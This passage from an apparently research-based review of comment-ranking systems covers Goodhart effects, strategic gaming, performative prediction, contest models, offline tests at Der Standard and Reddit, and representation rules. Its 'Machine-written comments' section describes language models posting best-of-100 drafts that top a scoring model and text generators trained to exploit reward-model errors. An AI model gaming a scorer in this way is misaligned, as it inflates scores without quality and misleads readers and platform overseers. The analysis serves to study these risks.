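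A variation on the earlier example shows why. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 for most comments, but 0.5% of comments contain something that earns them the highest scores even though their quality is only average. The top 5% of comments then have an average quality of 1.33. The top 1% average 1.01, because half of them are these overrated comments. The top 0.5% are all overrated and average 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that, in many cases with heavy-tailed errors, optimising a proxy to its limit produces nothing better than not optimising at all.

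Quality scores usually run from 0 to 1, which limits the size of their errors but does little to protect the ranking, because a ranking uses only the order of the scores. A worthless comment that scores 0.99 still ranks above a good one that scores 0.95.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are thick-tailed, selecting a smaller share of items than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive, where r is the correlation between the score and true quality. At a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe selection is about the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.7, the formula gives more than 100%, so no selection would be clearly safe. Real comment scores may have milder errors, but a high correlation on a test set doesn't show that they do, because a few hundred test comments may include none of the rare, extreme errors that end up at the top of a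 ranking.

It also matters which comments receive the errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to quality. With normal distributions, when m is a high cutoff for the score, they find:

average quality above the cutoff ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the errors, and c is the covariance between the two, which is negative if the errors tend to boost worse comments more. If quality varies more than the errors do, a + c must be positive, so raising the cutoff always raises the quality of the selected items. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign", even though score and quality become almost uncorrelated among those items.

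Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a "strong" case, in which errors are heavy-tailed and largest for the worst items, and quality falls towards its minimum as the cutoff rises. Comment sections could come close to this if commenters with little to say put the most effort into gaming the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies, which should help if the proxies' errors differ, but would help less if they all give higher scores for the same surface features, such as length.

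### How authors adapt

Commenters who know what a ranking rewards can change their comments to suit it. Strategic classification theory studies this response. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), Hardt and colleagues formalised the basic model in 2016. In this model, people can change the features a classifier uses without changing the quality it is meant to detect, and they do so whenever a better result is worth more to them than the effort.

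Suppose a comment needs a score of 0.7 to get a prominent place, and authors find it worthwhile to add up to 0.2 to their score with tricks. Any comment that would score at least 0.5 without tricks can now get a prominent place. The platform could raise the threshold to 0.9, which would restore the original selection if everyone used the tricks. But an author who scored 0.8 without tricks would lose their place, and many of those selected would have wasted effort on tricks. In a ranking, the threshold rises even if the platform does nothing, because each author has to beat the others.

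Some of the effort that commenters put into raising their scores also improves their comments. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) examines when a scoring rule can encourage this kind of effort. For example, a ranking might add up a measure of evidence and a measure of length. If an hour of research raises evidence by 2 points and length by 1, while an hour of padding raises length by 4, then with equal weights padding adds 4 points to the score and research adds 3. Research adds more only if evidence is weighted more than 1.5 times as heavily as length.

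The paper proves that if any reasonable rule can encourage the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. A platform may therefore not need a complicated formula, but it needs measures that an hour of research raises more than an hour of imitation does. If an hour of imitation raised both measures more, no choice of positive weights would help.

The platform also has to know which features make a comment better and which merely tend to appear in good comments. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) cites a proof that designing good incentives for improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect. For example, a model can predict quality accurately from links without showing whether adding a link improves a comment. The paper proposes learning from people's attempts to raise their scores. If commenters start adding links and independent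 raters don't like their comments any better, the platform learns that links are a poor feature to reward.

How people respond also depends on how far they are below the cutoff. In the model from *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), improving takes more effort but is reliable, while manipulation takes less but may fail. People just below the cutoff choose manipulation because they need only a small boost. If improving takes relatively little effort, people further away improve instead. If it takes a moderate amount, it is too much for those furthest away, and if it takes a lot, everyone who acts at all chooses manipulation. Moving the cutoff changes who does what, but not which of these patterns applies. To change the pattern, a platform would have to make manipulation harder or improvement easier, perhaps by helping authors find sources.

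*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. In one of its models, where some features reflect real improvement and others only gaming, there is a linear rule that classifies everyone correctly and leads everyone who can improve enough to do so. Features of a comment are harder to sort this way because, for example, a question mark can end a sincere question or a rhetorical one.

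### Retraining on a changed discussion

A platform can retrain its model when commenters adapt to it, but they will then adapt to the new model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) calls this a cat-and-mouse game. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data they are meant to predict. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this approach assumes the data change smoothly with the model, instead of modelling each person's goals. That assumption makes analysis easier but could fail in a comment section if a new trick for raising scores spread quickly.

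*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the main definitions. Let D(θ) be the comments and ratings that result when a platform uses model θ. The model is performatively stable if no other model would predict D(θ) better, so retraining on those data would not change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once in use, would have a lower error on the data that resulted. The two can differ because a stable model only has to predict D(θ) at least as well as other models would.

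*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of examples will converge to performative stability, however people respond to it. Christiano used the same type of guarantee to defend virtual moderation, so the cycle of commenters gaming the score and the model adapting can end.

However, neither stability nor optimality means that the discussion is good. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, the data that a stable model produces cannot show that another model would have been better. Suppose that under model A people write varied comments, which raters score 0.7 on average, and the model's typical error is 0.10. Under model B, people write formulaic comments, which raters score 0.4, and the typical error is 0.05. A platform that minimises prediction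 error would choose model B, even though model A leads to a better discussion.

Ordinary offline tests miss this problem because the comments in them were written before the model could influence anyone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar criticism of tests on fixed datasets. In their simple simulation, a recommender's suggestions changed a user's preferences, and this alone produced the harmful form of Goodhart's law. To detect such effects, a platform has to keep collecting human ratings of new comments and track both the ratings and the model's accuracy.

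### Competition for attention

A ranking also affects whether people comment at all. Economists have modelled commenting as a contest in which people put in effort to win attention. One early model, in *Incentivizing high-quality user-generated content* by Ghosh and McAfee, covers comments on news articles among other cases. It predicts a very large number of poor contributions if exposure does not depend on quality.

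*Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) models people who choose both whether to contribute and how good to make their contribution. Even a worthless contribution takes some effort, such as reading the question. Each contributor picks a quality at random from a range, because if they all chose the same quality, any one of them could win by doing slightly better.

A version with two commenters shows how the ranking affects their choices. Suppose the top place is worth 1 to a commenter, writing the worst possible comment reduces the payoff by 0.2, and each additional unit of quality reduces it by 1. The table gives the solution for three values of second place, with the best comment's quality set to 0 if nobody comments.

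| Value of second place | Chance that each person comments | Average quality per comment | Average quality of the best comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.33 |

With two contributors, if the site hides the second comment completely, people sometimes stay away. If second place gets too much attention, they comment but make less effort. The best result comes from giving second place just enough attention to make a minimal comment worth writing. Ghosh and McAfee prove this for any number of contributors: every rank except the last should get as much attention as possible, and the last should get only that minimum. When commenting takes little effort, this means showing every contribution except the worst. A ranking that buries most of a thread gives many comments less attention than this.

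*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2014) compares a strict ranking with a system that shares attention in proportion to positive ratings. As the available attention grows without limit, the strict ranking almost certainly produces higher quality, while the proportional system attracts more contributions.

Fees create a similar trade-off. Ghosh and McAfee find that when a site can move rewards freely between contributors, as it can with points or money, charging everyone a small entry fee and giving the proceeds to the winner can improve the best contribution. Paying people to enter does not improve it, though it may raise the average. This gives some support to the deposits Dai proposed, but only if the best comments matter more to the platform than the number of people who take part.

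Ghosh notes in *Social Computing and User-generated Content* that these models reduce quality to a single number, ignore the value of contributions as a set, and have everyone contribute at once rather than after reading what others wrote. Ghosh and McAfee also assume that everyone is equally able. *Incentivizing High-quality Content from Heterogeneous Users* (2014) instead gives each person a different upper limit on quality. When abilities differ, people who expect to rank low have less reason to join, so a ranking could raise average quality just by changing who takes part.

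An imperfect ranking can still encourage effort. Ghosh describes work with Hummel on contests in which both expertise and effort affect quality. If the site ranks contributions perfectly, such a contest can never produce the outcome the site wants most, but it can if the ranking is noisy enough. This is probably because a tiny improvement can decide who wins under a perfect ranking, while noise makes rewards change more gradually with effort.

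That result concerns random noise, which authors cannot exploit. A learned score also has systematic errors, which authors can exploit because they compete on the score rather than on true quality. In the two-person example, each author is willing to put in up to 0.8 units of effort to raise a comment's rank. If imitating quality takes a quarter as much effort as achieving it, all of that effort goes into imitation. Scores rise as high as 3.2, but true quality stays at 0. Authors waste more effort on imitation when the top place is more valuable.

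### The data loop

A ranking also shapes the data from which its model learns. If the model wrongly gives a comment a low score, few people read it and so few vote on it. Retraining the model on votes then reinforces the error. Lerman and Hogg's story rankings stopped changing in a similar way when they sorted by popularity. The problem is worse with a learned score because the model can repeat the same mistake on every similar comment later.

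Counting votes per view, instead of total votes, removes part of the distortion. Suppose 900 readers of a thread see comment A and 90 upvote it, while 50 see comment B and 10 upvote it. A has nine times as many votes, but only 10% of its viewers upvoted it, compared with 20% for B. This comparison is fair only if the two groups of viewers are similar, and people who scroll to the bottom of a thread may vote differently from those who read only the top.

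Random display makes the groups similar. The site shows some comments in random places and records how likely each comment was to appear there. It can then divide a comment's votes by its probability of being shown. If the site had shown A to a random 90% of visitors and B to a random 5%, A would have an estimated 100 votes from a full audience and B 200. The estimate for B is much less certain, since the 95% Wilson interval for 10 votes from 50 viewers runs from 11% to 33%. Random display also promotes some bad comments. The site can promote fewer of them by randomising only among comments that already score fairly well, but then it learns nothing about good comments that the model puts at the bottom.

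Even votes from randomly chosen viewers measure popularity, which may differ from the judgement the model is meant to predict. Audits address this by having trusted people judge a sample of comments without seeing their scores or votes. A random sample of 1,000 comments is enough to estimate the model's error rate to within about 3 percentage points.

A random sample is poor at finding targeted manipulation. If an attack affects one comment in 1,000, a random audit of 1,000 comments has a 37% chance of missing it. The platform should also audit more of the comments at the top, where errors do the most harm, and some that the model ranked low despite support from readers.

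Moderators could also review the cases where people are likely to disagree. *Venire* (2024) presents a machine-learning system that picks out contentious moderation cases and recommends them for panel review. In simulations on a large public toxicity dataset, its model was effective at choosing which cases to send. This makes good use of moderators' time, but it cannot replace a random sample because it will miss errors in cases that look easy. The sockpuppet attack could create such errors, since the model would predict with high confidence that the rival's comment should be hidden.

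### Machine-written comments

Language models make imitation easier. In a 2016 discussion of virtual moderation, Christiano predicted that sophisticated manipulation would become easier as AI improved, and saw a significant chance that automated participants would break many norms of online discussion within a decade or two. In the contest models, when imitation becomes easier, commenters compete for rank more by exploiting the score's errors.

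An author with access to the scoring model, or to a similar one, can have a language model write 100 drafts and post the one that scores highest. Suppose the drafts' scores follow the same standard normal distribution as the scores of other people's comments. The best of 100 drafts will then score 2.51 on average, and an ordinary comment will have a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher. In a thread with 205 ordinary comments, the average thread length at Der Standard, about two would rank above it. If authors added 20 such comments to the thread, they would take about nine of the top ten places.

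The quality of the chosen drafts would depend on why some drafts score higher than others. If the correlation between score and quality among the drafts were 0.7, the chosen drafts would average 1.76 on quality, and readers would benefit. But drafts by one model on one topic may differ mainly in wording, which would lower the correlation. If it were 0.3, the chosen drafts would average 0.75 on quality. Ordinary comments with the same score would still average 1.76, so a high score would be weaker evidence of quality when the author had tried many drafts.

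Developers can go further and train a language model to write text that a scoring model rates highly. They commonly train chatbots this way, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examines whether this penalty keeps the score from becoming misleading. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary, if the scores are heavy-tailed, some way of writing always earns an arbitrarily high score with only a small penalty, despite its low true quality. A comment generator could learn to write this way while its comments still looked normal on average.

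A ranking that uses only a comment's text is the easiest to game, because the author can test every draft before posting. Perspective API made such testing easy by returning scores to anyone with access. A model that also uses readers' votes is harder to test in private, though an attacker can add fake votes. Keeping the scoring model secret and limiting the number of queries would make high-scoring drafts harder to find, but secrecy also makes it harder for honest authors to learn what the site values. Blind human ratings of the highest-ranked comments can reveal a drop in quality without secrecy, whether people or machines wrote the comments.

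## Tests on past discussions: which comments and whose views reach the top

An offline test re-orders existing comments and measures the new order without showing it to anyone. Researchers can therefore compare dozens of rankings on the same threads cheaply and without risk to readers. The results show which comments each ranking would have put at the top. If there are data on who approved of which comments, the results also show whose views would have reached the top.

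### What readers and editors prefer

Böwing and Gildersleve studied 1.2 million comments under 5,874 articles that Der Standard published in September and October 2022. Registered readers can vote comments up or down. In about a quarter of the threads, staff and volunteers pinned editors' picks to the top, four per thread on average. Below these, the site shows the newest comments first unless a reader changes the setting.

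Comments that more people see get more upvotes and more downvotes, so Böwing and Gildersleve modelled the two separately and compared them. For example, comments that addressed someone as "you" got 7% more upvotes than otherwise similar comments but 33% more downvotes, so their ratio of upvotes to downvotes was about 20% lower. They used another model to estimate how each feature changed the odds that editors would pick a comment.

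The table shows the estimated change when a comment addresses someone as "you" or scores one standard deviation higher on one of the other features. Lexical diversity is the variety of a comment's vocabulary.

| Feature of the comment | Readers: ratio of upvotes to downvotes | Editors: odds of a pick |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | +4% | +15% |
| Similarity to the article | +4% | no clear effect |
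| Lexical diversity | −3% | +73% |
| Reading difficulty | −2% | +14% |
| Number of sentences | −5% | +9% |
| Addresses someone as "you" | −20% | +24% |
| Author's number of followers | +18% | +11% |

Readers and editors both favoured positive comments and authors with many followers, but they disagreed about style. Editors liked longer, more complex comments addressed directly to someone, and readers liked these less. Most of the readers' preferences were weak, but an author's following mattered far more to them than tone or vocabulary, so a ranking by votes would tend to favour people already well known on the site.

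To measure how far the two groups agreed, Böwing and Gildersleve compared the pinned comments in each thread with the same number of top-voted ones. They divided the number of comments that were on both lists by the number that were on at least one. If a thread has four pinned comments and three of them are also among its four top-voted comments, the overlap is 3/5, or 60%. The average overlap was 59.5% when comments were ranked by upvotes and 54.8% when they were ranked by net votes, compared with 17.2% in the earlier study of the New York Times.

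The true agreement between readers and editors at Der Standard is probably lower, because pinning a comment brings it more votes. In one model, pinned comments had about seven times as many upvotes as otherwise similar comments, though some of that difference may arise because editors notice and pin comments that are already popular. Böwing and Gildersleve conclude that the gap between readers' and editors' choices is at least 40.5%.

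### Comparing 66 rankings

Böwing and Gildersleve then re-ordered every thread in 66 ways. They combined 11 basic orders, such as newest first or most upvotes first, with two ways of treating editors' picks (pinned or not) and three ways of treating replies (hidden, shown under the comment they answer, or ranked separately). Four of the basic orders came from models, two predicting upvotes and two predicting editors' picks.

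To compare the results, they devised the Feature-Oriented Ranking Utility Metric (FORUM). It measures how early a ranking shows comments that score high on a chosen feature, compared with the best possible, worst possible and random orders. For the first i comments, let S be their total score on the feature. Let R be the total that a random order would give on average, B the highest possible total and W the lowest. Then:

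G(i) = (S − R) / (B − R) if S is at least R

G(i) = (S − R) / (R − W) if S is less than R

FORUM for the first n comments = [ G(1) + G(2) + … + G(n) ] / n

A score of 1 means the best possible order, −1 the worst, and about 0 no better than random. Suppose four comments score 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a ranking shows the 3 first and the 4 second. A first comment chosen at random would score 2.5 on average, so the ranking gains 0.5 out of a possible 1.5, and G(1) is 0.33. The first two comments total 7, the highest possible, so G(2) is 1. FORUM for the first two comments is the average of G(1) and G(2), 0.67, and would have been 1 if the ranking had shown the 4 first and the 3 second.

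Böwing and Gildersleve calculated FORUM for sentiment (how positive the comment is), relevance (how closely its wording matches the article), lexical diversity, and reading difficulty. The next table shows how some of the orders changed FORUM for the first ten comments compared with a random order, with replies ranked separately and nothing pinned.

| Order | Sentiment | Relevance | Lexical diversity | Reading difficulty |
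|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Newest first | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Most upvotes | −0.04 | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Predicted upvotes (regression) | −0.12 | +0.30 | +0.42 | +0.27 |
| Predicted upvotes (decision trees) | −0.09 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| Predicted picks (regression) | −0.02 | +0.26 | +0.31 | +0.19 |
| Predicted picks (decision trees) | −0.02 | +0.26 | +0.32 | +0.20 |

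Sorting by votes, predicted votes or predicted picks moved relevant, varied and difficult comments up, but sorting by the predictions had larger effects. Sorting by the regression model's predicted upvotes raised lexical diversity twice as much as sorting by the upvotes themselves. Böwing and Gildersleve point out that the models used the four features as inputs. Real votes also depend on other things, such as whether a joke is funny, which weakens the link between votes and vocabulary. A model whose only input was lexical diversity would sort comments perfectly by it, even if vocabulary explained just 1% of the differences in votes. Ranking by a model's score can therefore turn a weak preference in the training data into a strong pattern at the top of the thread.

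Readers gave positive comments a better ratio of upvotes to downvotes, yet sorting by upvotes put slightly more negative comments at the top. In the models, a more positive tone went with 2% fewer upvotes and 6% fewer downvotes, so positive comments ranked lower when only upvotes counted. Sorting by predicted upvotes made this effect stronger. Editors preferred positive comments, but the predicted-picks rankings also lowered sentiment a little, perhaps because the models behind them relied heavily on votes and replies.

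That reliance also limits how soon a site could use such a ranking. When Böwing and Gildersleve gave a model only the information available when a comment is posted, it identified 0.03% of the editors' picks. With votes, replies and other later information, the regression model identified 82% and the decision-tree model 94%. The 0.03% figure probably understates how well the early model could rank comments, since picks are so rare that hardly any comment has an even chance of becoming one, and ranking only requires estimating which comments are likelier than others. But the large improvement resembles the result at NU.nl, where models also depended on signals that may partly result from the pick.

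Keeping replies under the comments they answer can undo much of a ranking's effect. Two-thirds of Der Standard's comments are replies. When Böwing and Gildersleve kept them in place, the effect of ranking by predicted upvotes (regression) on lexical diversity fell from 0.42 to about 0.19, because replies moved up with each highly ranked comment. With comments in random order, hiding replies raised relevance by 0.18, since replies tend to discuss the previous comment more than the article. Pinning editors' picks raised lexical diversity by 0.10, half as much as sorting the whole thread by upvotes, although it moved only a few comments.

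A ranking can also affect the top comments differently from the whole thread. Showing the least downvoted comments first raised lexical diversity among the first ten comments by 0.07 but lowered it across the full discussion by 0.05. Since most people read only the top comments, a test that averages over the full thread could lead to the wrong choice of ranking.

Der Standard's default order scored close to random on all four features, so a ranking could make the top comments either better or worse. FORUM scores alone don't show which has happened, because a varied vocabulary doesn't make an argument good. FORUM also compares comments only with others in the same thread, so a ranking can score 1 even when every comment is poor. Böwing and Gildersleve advise against optimising any single FORUM score.

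### When the same model ranks and grades

To test whether the top comments are good, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, measured quality using ratings by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They collected 96,123 posts from 11 Reddit forums where people seek advice about mental health, and 3.16 million comments replying directly to those posts. GPT-4 rated each comment from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, including relevance, empathy, encouragement and practical suggestions. The average of the seven ratings was the comment's quality score.

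Ye and colleagues compared Reddit's ranking by votes with a ranking by this score.

| Comments included | Average score, ranked by Reddit | Average score, ranked by GPT-4's ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 5.63 | 7.83 | 39% |
| Top 3 | 5.74 | 7.45 | 30% |
| Top 5 | 5.72 | 7.17 | 25% |
| Top 10 | 5.62 | 6.54 | 16% |

The comparison is circular because it uses the same ratings to sort the comments and to judge the result. Suppose the ratings were random numbers from a bell curve with an average of 5.63 and a standard deviation of 1.06. The posts had about 33 comments each on average, and the highest of 33 such numbers averages 7.83. Sorting by random numbers would therefore also "improve" the top comment by 39%. The size of the improvement reflects how much the ratings vary within a thread, not whether people would find the new top comment more helpful.

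Ye and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the result an upper bound on quality as the language model rates it. They rely on other research for the claim that such ratings agree well with human ones, and the real improvement depends on that agreement.

The study's other findings are more informative because they use the ratings only to measure quality. A comment's rank by upvotes was almost unrelated to its rated quality (a correlation of 0.08 in the expected direction). The top tenth of comments in Reddit's order even scored lower than the next tenth. Timing seems to be part of the reason. Comments from the first half hour scored lower than those from the second, but the earliest comments received the most upvotes. They received more than they would have if voters had arrived at a steady rate and chosen at random among the comments already posted, which suggests their high position brought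 them extra votes.

When two comments have the same number of upvotes, Reddit puts the older one first. Ye and colleagues tried breaking ties at random instead, and the top tenth of comments then scored higher in GPT-4's ratings than the next tenth. The ratings did not influence the new order, so the improvement is not circular. Errors in the ratings could still matter if they favoured later comments, for example because people who take longer to reply write more and GPT-4 overrates long comments.

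Human judges who had no part in the ranking provide a stronger check. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), people judged comments on programmers' code from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They ranked the top-voted comments significantly better than those with the second or third most votes. They did not clearly prefer the second to the third, but those two had similar vote counts, with medians of 3 and 2, compared with 6 for the top comment. Votes therefore seem to identify the best comment reasonably well in a technical forum, at least when one is clearly ahead in votes.

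The same method would work for predicted quality. People who don't know the model's scores could compare its top comments with those from another ranking. A second language model could make the comparison more cheaply, but the two models might share a bias toward long, polished comments, which would make the test partly circular again.

### Diverse approval

The top comments can leave out some of the views in a thread even when the quality score is accurate. One side can fill the top places if its comments score only slightly higher, either because they are better or because the model misjudges the other side's dialect. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem and a possible remedy.

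One way to involve both sides is to rank by diverse approval, which Facebook has used for comments. This score is high only when groups who usually disagree both approve of a comment. Revel and colleagues define it as the lowest approval rate in any group:

diverse approval = minimum over all groups g of (members of g who approve) / (members of g)

Suppose 90% of left-leaning readers and 10% of right-leaning readers approve of one comment, while 40% of each group approve of another. The first comment has a diverse approval of 0.10 and the second 0.40, so the second ranks higher. If the groups are equally large, this places the second comment above the first even though the first has more approval overall (50% against 40%).

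Diverse approval rewards agreement between groups, but it can leave most people in both groups without a comment they support. Revel and colleagues illustrate this using a platform with six users and three places to fill. In a version of their example, users A, B and C lean left, and D, E and F lean right.

| Comment | Who approves | Left | Right | Diverse approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | C and D | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
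| 4 | A, B and C | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0 |
| 5 | D, E and F | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0 |

The platform would show comments 1, 2 and 3. C and D would approve of all three, and the other four users would approve of none.

### Justified representation

Justified representation, a rule from the theory of committee elections, prevents this outcome. If a platform has n users and k places to fill, then in every group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same comment, at least one member must approve of a selected comment. The threshold n/k is the number of users per place, so a group of that size has a claim to one place.

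In the example, the threshold is 6/3 = 2. A and B both approve of comment 4 and nothing else, so the platform has to include it. For the same reason, it has to include comment 5 for E and F. One of comments 1, 2 and 3 can take the remaining place, and all six users now have a comment they approve of.

Simply counting approvals would also have worked here, because comments 4 and 5 have three each and the others have two. But it fails when one group is larger. In another of Revel and colleagues' examples, 60 people approve of ten comments, 40 other people approve of ten different ones, and the platform has ten places. The ten comments approved by the larger group fill every place, and the other 40 people get none of the comments they approve of.

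Justified representation requires only one satisfied member per group, but the members who are still unrepresented can form a group of their own. If the platform showed something that only one of the 40 people liked, the other 39 would still exceed the threshold of ten and share an approved comment, so the rule would apply to them too. It therefore guarantees that fewer than n/k supporters of any comment are left without a displayed comment they approve of.

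But justified representation does not guarantee a proportional share. In the same example, nine comments from the larger group and one from the smaller would satisfy it, although a proportional split would be six to four. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) accordingly links justified representation to diversity rather than proportionality, where diversity means giving as many people as possible at least one choice they approve of.

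Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, note that if a platform has seven places, two very popular comments may be enough to satisfy the rule, which then doesn't restrict which comments fill the other five. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns every user to one selected comment and spreads users evenly among the comments. If n/k or more users all approve of a comment, at least one of them must be assigned to it. Several selected comments can still appeal to the same people, so Hafid and colleagues added a condition that favours comments with different supporters. No method they tested was best on every criterion, but theirs offered the best compromise between proportional representation and diversity when choosing about one to five comments.

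Justified representation is attractive to platforms partly because it needs no information about users' politics, race or religion. The groups come from users' approvals, so they can differ between an article about a city budget and one about basketball. The platform still has to decide whose approvals count, for example those of everyone on the site or only those of people who saw the post.

### What representation can cost

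Requiring representation may force a platform to show comments that score lower on whatever it wants to promote. Revel and colleagues measure this cost as a ratio:

price = highest possible total score / highest possible total score with justified representation

A price of 1 means that requiring representation does not reduce total diverse approval. In the six-user example, comments 1, 2 and 3 have a total diverse approval of 1 and the representative set has a total of 1/3, so the price is 3.

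A classifier that scores comments only by their text takes no account of which ones users approve of, so requiring representation can lower the total score of the selected comments by any factor, however large. Suppose three equal groups each approve of a different comment, and the classifier gives each of those comments 0.01. Three other comments, which nobody approves of, score 0.90 each. If three comments are selected, representation requires the three low-scoring ones, which total 0.03 instead of 2.70, a 90-fold reduction. The reduction would be larger if the classifier gave them even lower scores.

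If comments that nobody approves of always score 0, as they do with diverse approval, the total score can fall by a factor of at most k, the number of places. For a ranking by number of approvals, the largest possible factor grows only in proportion to the square root of k. These limits are still high. With ten places, the first would allow a loss of 90% of the total score.

The worst case is much milder when users fall into a few groups. If everyone belongs to one of γ groups, and all the members of each group approve of at least one comment in common, then for any score and any k greater than γ:

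price ≤ k / (k − γ)

In the proof, the platform first picks one comment for each group that all the group's members approve of. This gives every user a comment they support and takes up at most γ places. The platform then fills the other k − γ places by score alone. The k − γ highest-scoring comments have at least (k − γ)/k of the total score of the top k.

With eight places and two groups, the price is therefore at most 8/6, or 1.33, so the platform loses no more than a quarter of the total score. With three places and two groups, the limit is 3, which is the price in the six-user example. Representation could thus greatly reduce the total score of the few comments that most people read, even if it only slightly reduces the total for a longer list.

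Real groups are rarely unanimous, so Revel and colleagues also analysed users whose preferences are scattered around a typical ranking for their group. With more scatter, it takes more comments to satisfy each group, so the upper limit on the price rises. In their simulations with two opposed groups, the price stayed close to 1 when scatter was low, rose as scatter increased, and fell again once preferences were so varied that few large groups agreed on any comment.

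### A test on opinions about campus protests

Revel and colleagues tested the rule on data from Remesh, a platform where people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. In two sessions in the summer of 2024, each with about 300 Americans, participants answered a total of ten questions about campus protests. For each question, the researchers selected eight comments from a pool of 103 to 310. With 300 participants, a group needed about 38 members to have a claim to one of the eight places.

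They ranked the comments by three scores. The first, engagement, was the number of users who approved of a comment. The second, diverse approval, was the lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users. The third was the average of Perspective API's seven bridging attributes.

Finding the best representative set is computationally hard, so they used a shortcut. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the comment that the most unrepresented users approve of, stopping when no comment has at least n/k such supporters. It then fills the remaining places by score. In the table, a user is unrepresented if they approved of none of the eight comments.

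| Score | Questions where the score's own top eight already satisfied the rule | Unrepresented users without the rule | Unrepresented users with the rule | Average price of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective's bridging attributes | 10 of 10 | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

For Perspective, the paper's results for individual questions give slightly different averages: 5% of users unrepresented without the rule, and a price of 1.12.

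The rule greatly reduced the number of unrepresented users when comments were ranked by engagement or diverse approval, and it lowered the total score by about 5%. The number fell on nine of the ten questions, and on the other the share stayed at 8% for engagement and 5% for diverse approval. Revel and colleagues report gains for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users alike, although the rule does not use political labels. The score fell only slightly because the algorithm never needed more than two comments to satisfy the rule, which left at least six places to fill by score.

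The classifier's result is the most surprising because, in theory, a text classifier can conflict with representation without limit, yet its top eight comments satisfied the rule on every question. The true price of the rule was therefore 1, since a platform could have kept those comments unchanged. The price of 1.18 came from the shortcut, which adds widely supported comments first without checking whether the original set already satisfies the rule.

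For example, participants who were asked how to limit inappropriate protests wrote several long answers that Perspective scored highly. The shortcut replaced two of these with a comment suggesting body searches and a strong police presence, and another that read only "Crowd control; dialogue." The total score fell by about 14%, but the share of unrepresented users stayed at 1%. Checking the original set first would have avoided this loss.

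The classifier may have done so well for several reasons. The worst case can only happen if a classifier gives very low scores to comments that large groups support, and nothing suggests that Perspective did so. Revel and colleagues suggest that bridging attributes may appeal to a wider range of people, whereas diverse approval only measures agreement between three political groups. The questions may also have been an easy test, since one or two comments were enough to satisfy the rule for each one.

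The result may also be partly an artefact of the data. Each participant voted on only a few comments, so Remesh used a model to estimate how likely they were to agree with the rest. Revel and colleagues counted a probability above 50% as approval. They warn that this model may predict more agreement with longer texts, which also get higher scores from Perspective. The comments Perspective ranked highly were much longer than those chosen by the other two scores. If the estimates were biased this way, the classifier would appear to represent people who might not have approved of its choices. Researchers could check this by using only participants' actual votes, or by testing whether sorting by length represents people just as well.

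Even with accurate votes, the rule affects only which comments are in the top eight, not their order. A minority's only comment could be in eighth place, where few readers would reach it. A platform could also require representation in the top three, but with fewer places the rule may lower the predicted quality of the selected comments more.

### How readers and authors might react

Offline tests don't show how people would react to a new order. The votes that Böwing and Gildersleve used came from people who had seen Der Standard's usual order, with pinned comments at the top. Under another ranking, different comments would have collected votes, so any ranking based on votes would have produced a different order from the one they tested. Ye and colleagues changed the tie-breaking rule only after all the votes were in, so they could not measure how much an early advantage grows as more people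 vote.

Readers may also dislike comments that score well. Editors' picks at Der Standard were longer and harder to read than other comments, and some participants in Jigsaw's survey experiment found long comments tiring. If readers skip long comments or leave the thread, the average quality of the comments they read could fall even though the top comments have improved.

Commenters' reactions could change the result even more, because a ranking can only choose from the comments that people write. Suppose a thread has 40 comments whose quality follows a bell curve, and a model's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with quality. The ten highest-scoring comments would then be about 0.87 standard deviations better than average. If the new ranking discouraged half of the commenters from posting, regardless of the quality of their comments, the top ten of the remaining 20 comments would be only about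 0.54 standard deviations better than average. An offline test would give 0.87 in both cases, because it assumes that people would write the same 40 comments under the new ranking.

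## Experiments that show readers different comments

Offline tests don't measure how readers react to comments, so researchers also show different comments to randomly assigned groups of people and compare their responses. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups can be attributed to the comments. In most of these experiments, people see a mock-up of a comment section once and answer questions immediately afterwards.

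### How position affects attention

Chan and colleagues moved posts to different positions in screenshots of Reddit's popular feed while keeping each post's neighbours almost the same, which isolates the effect of position. Participants had two minutes to choose one to three posts they wanted to read more about, and they did this for three different sets of posts.

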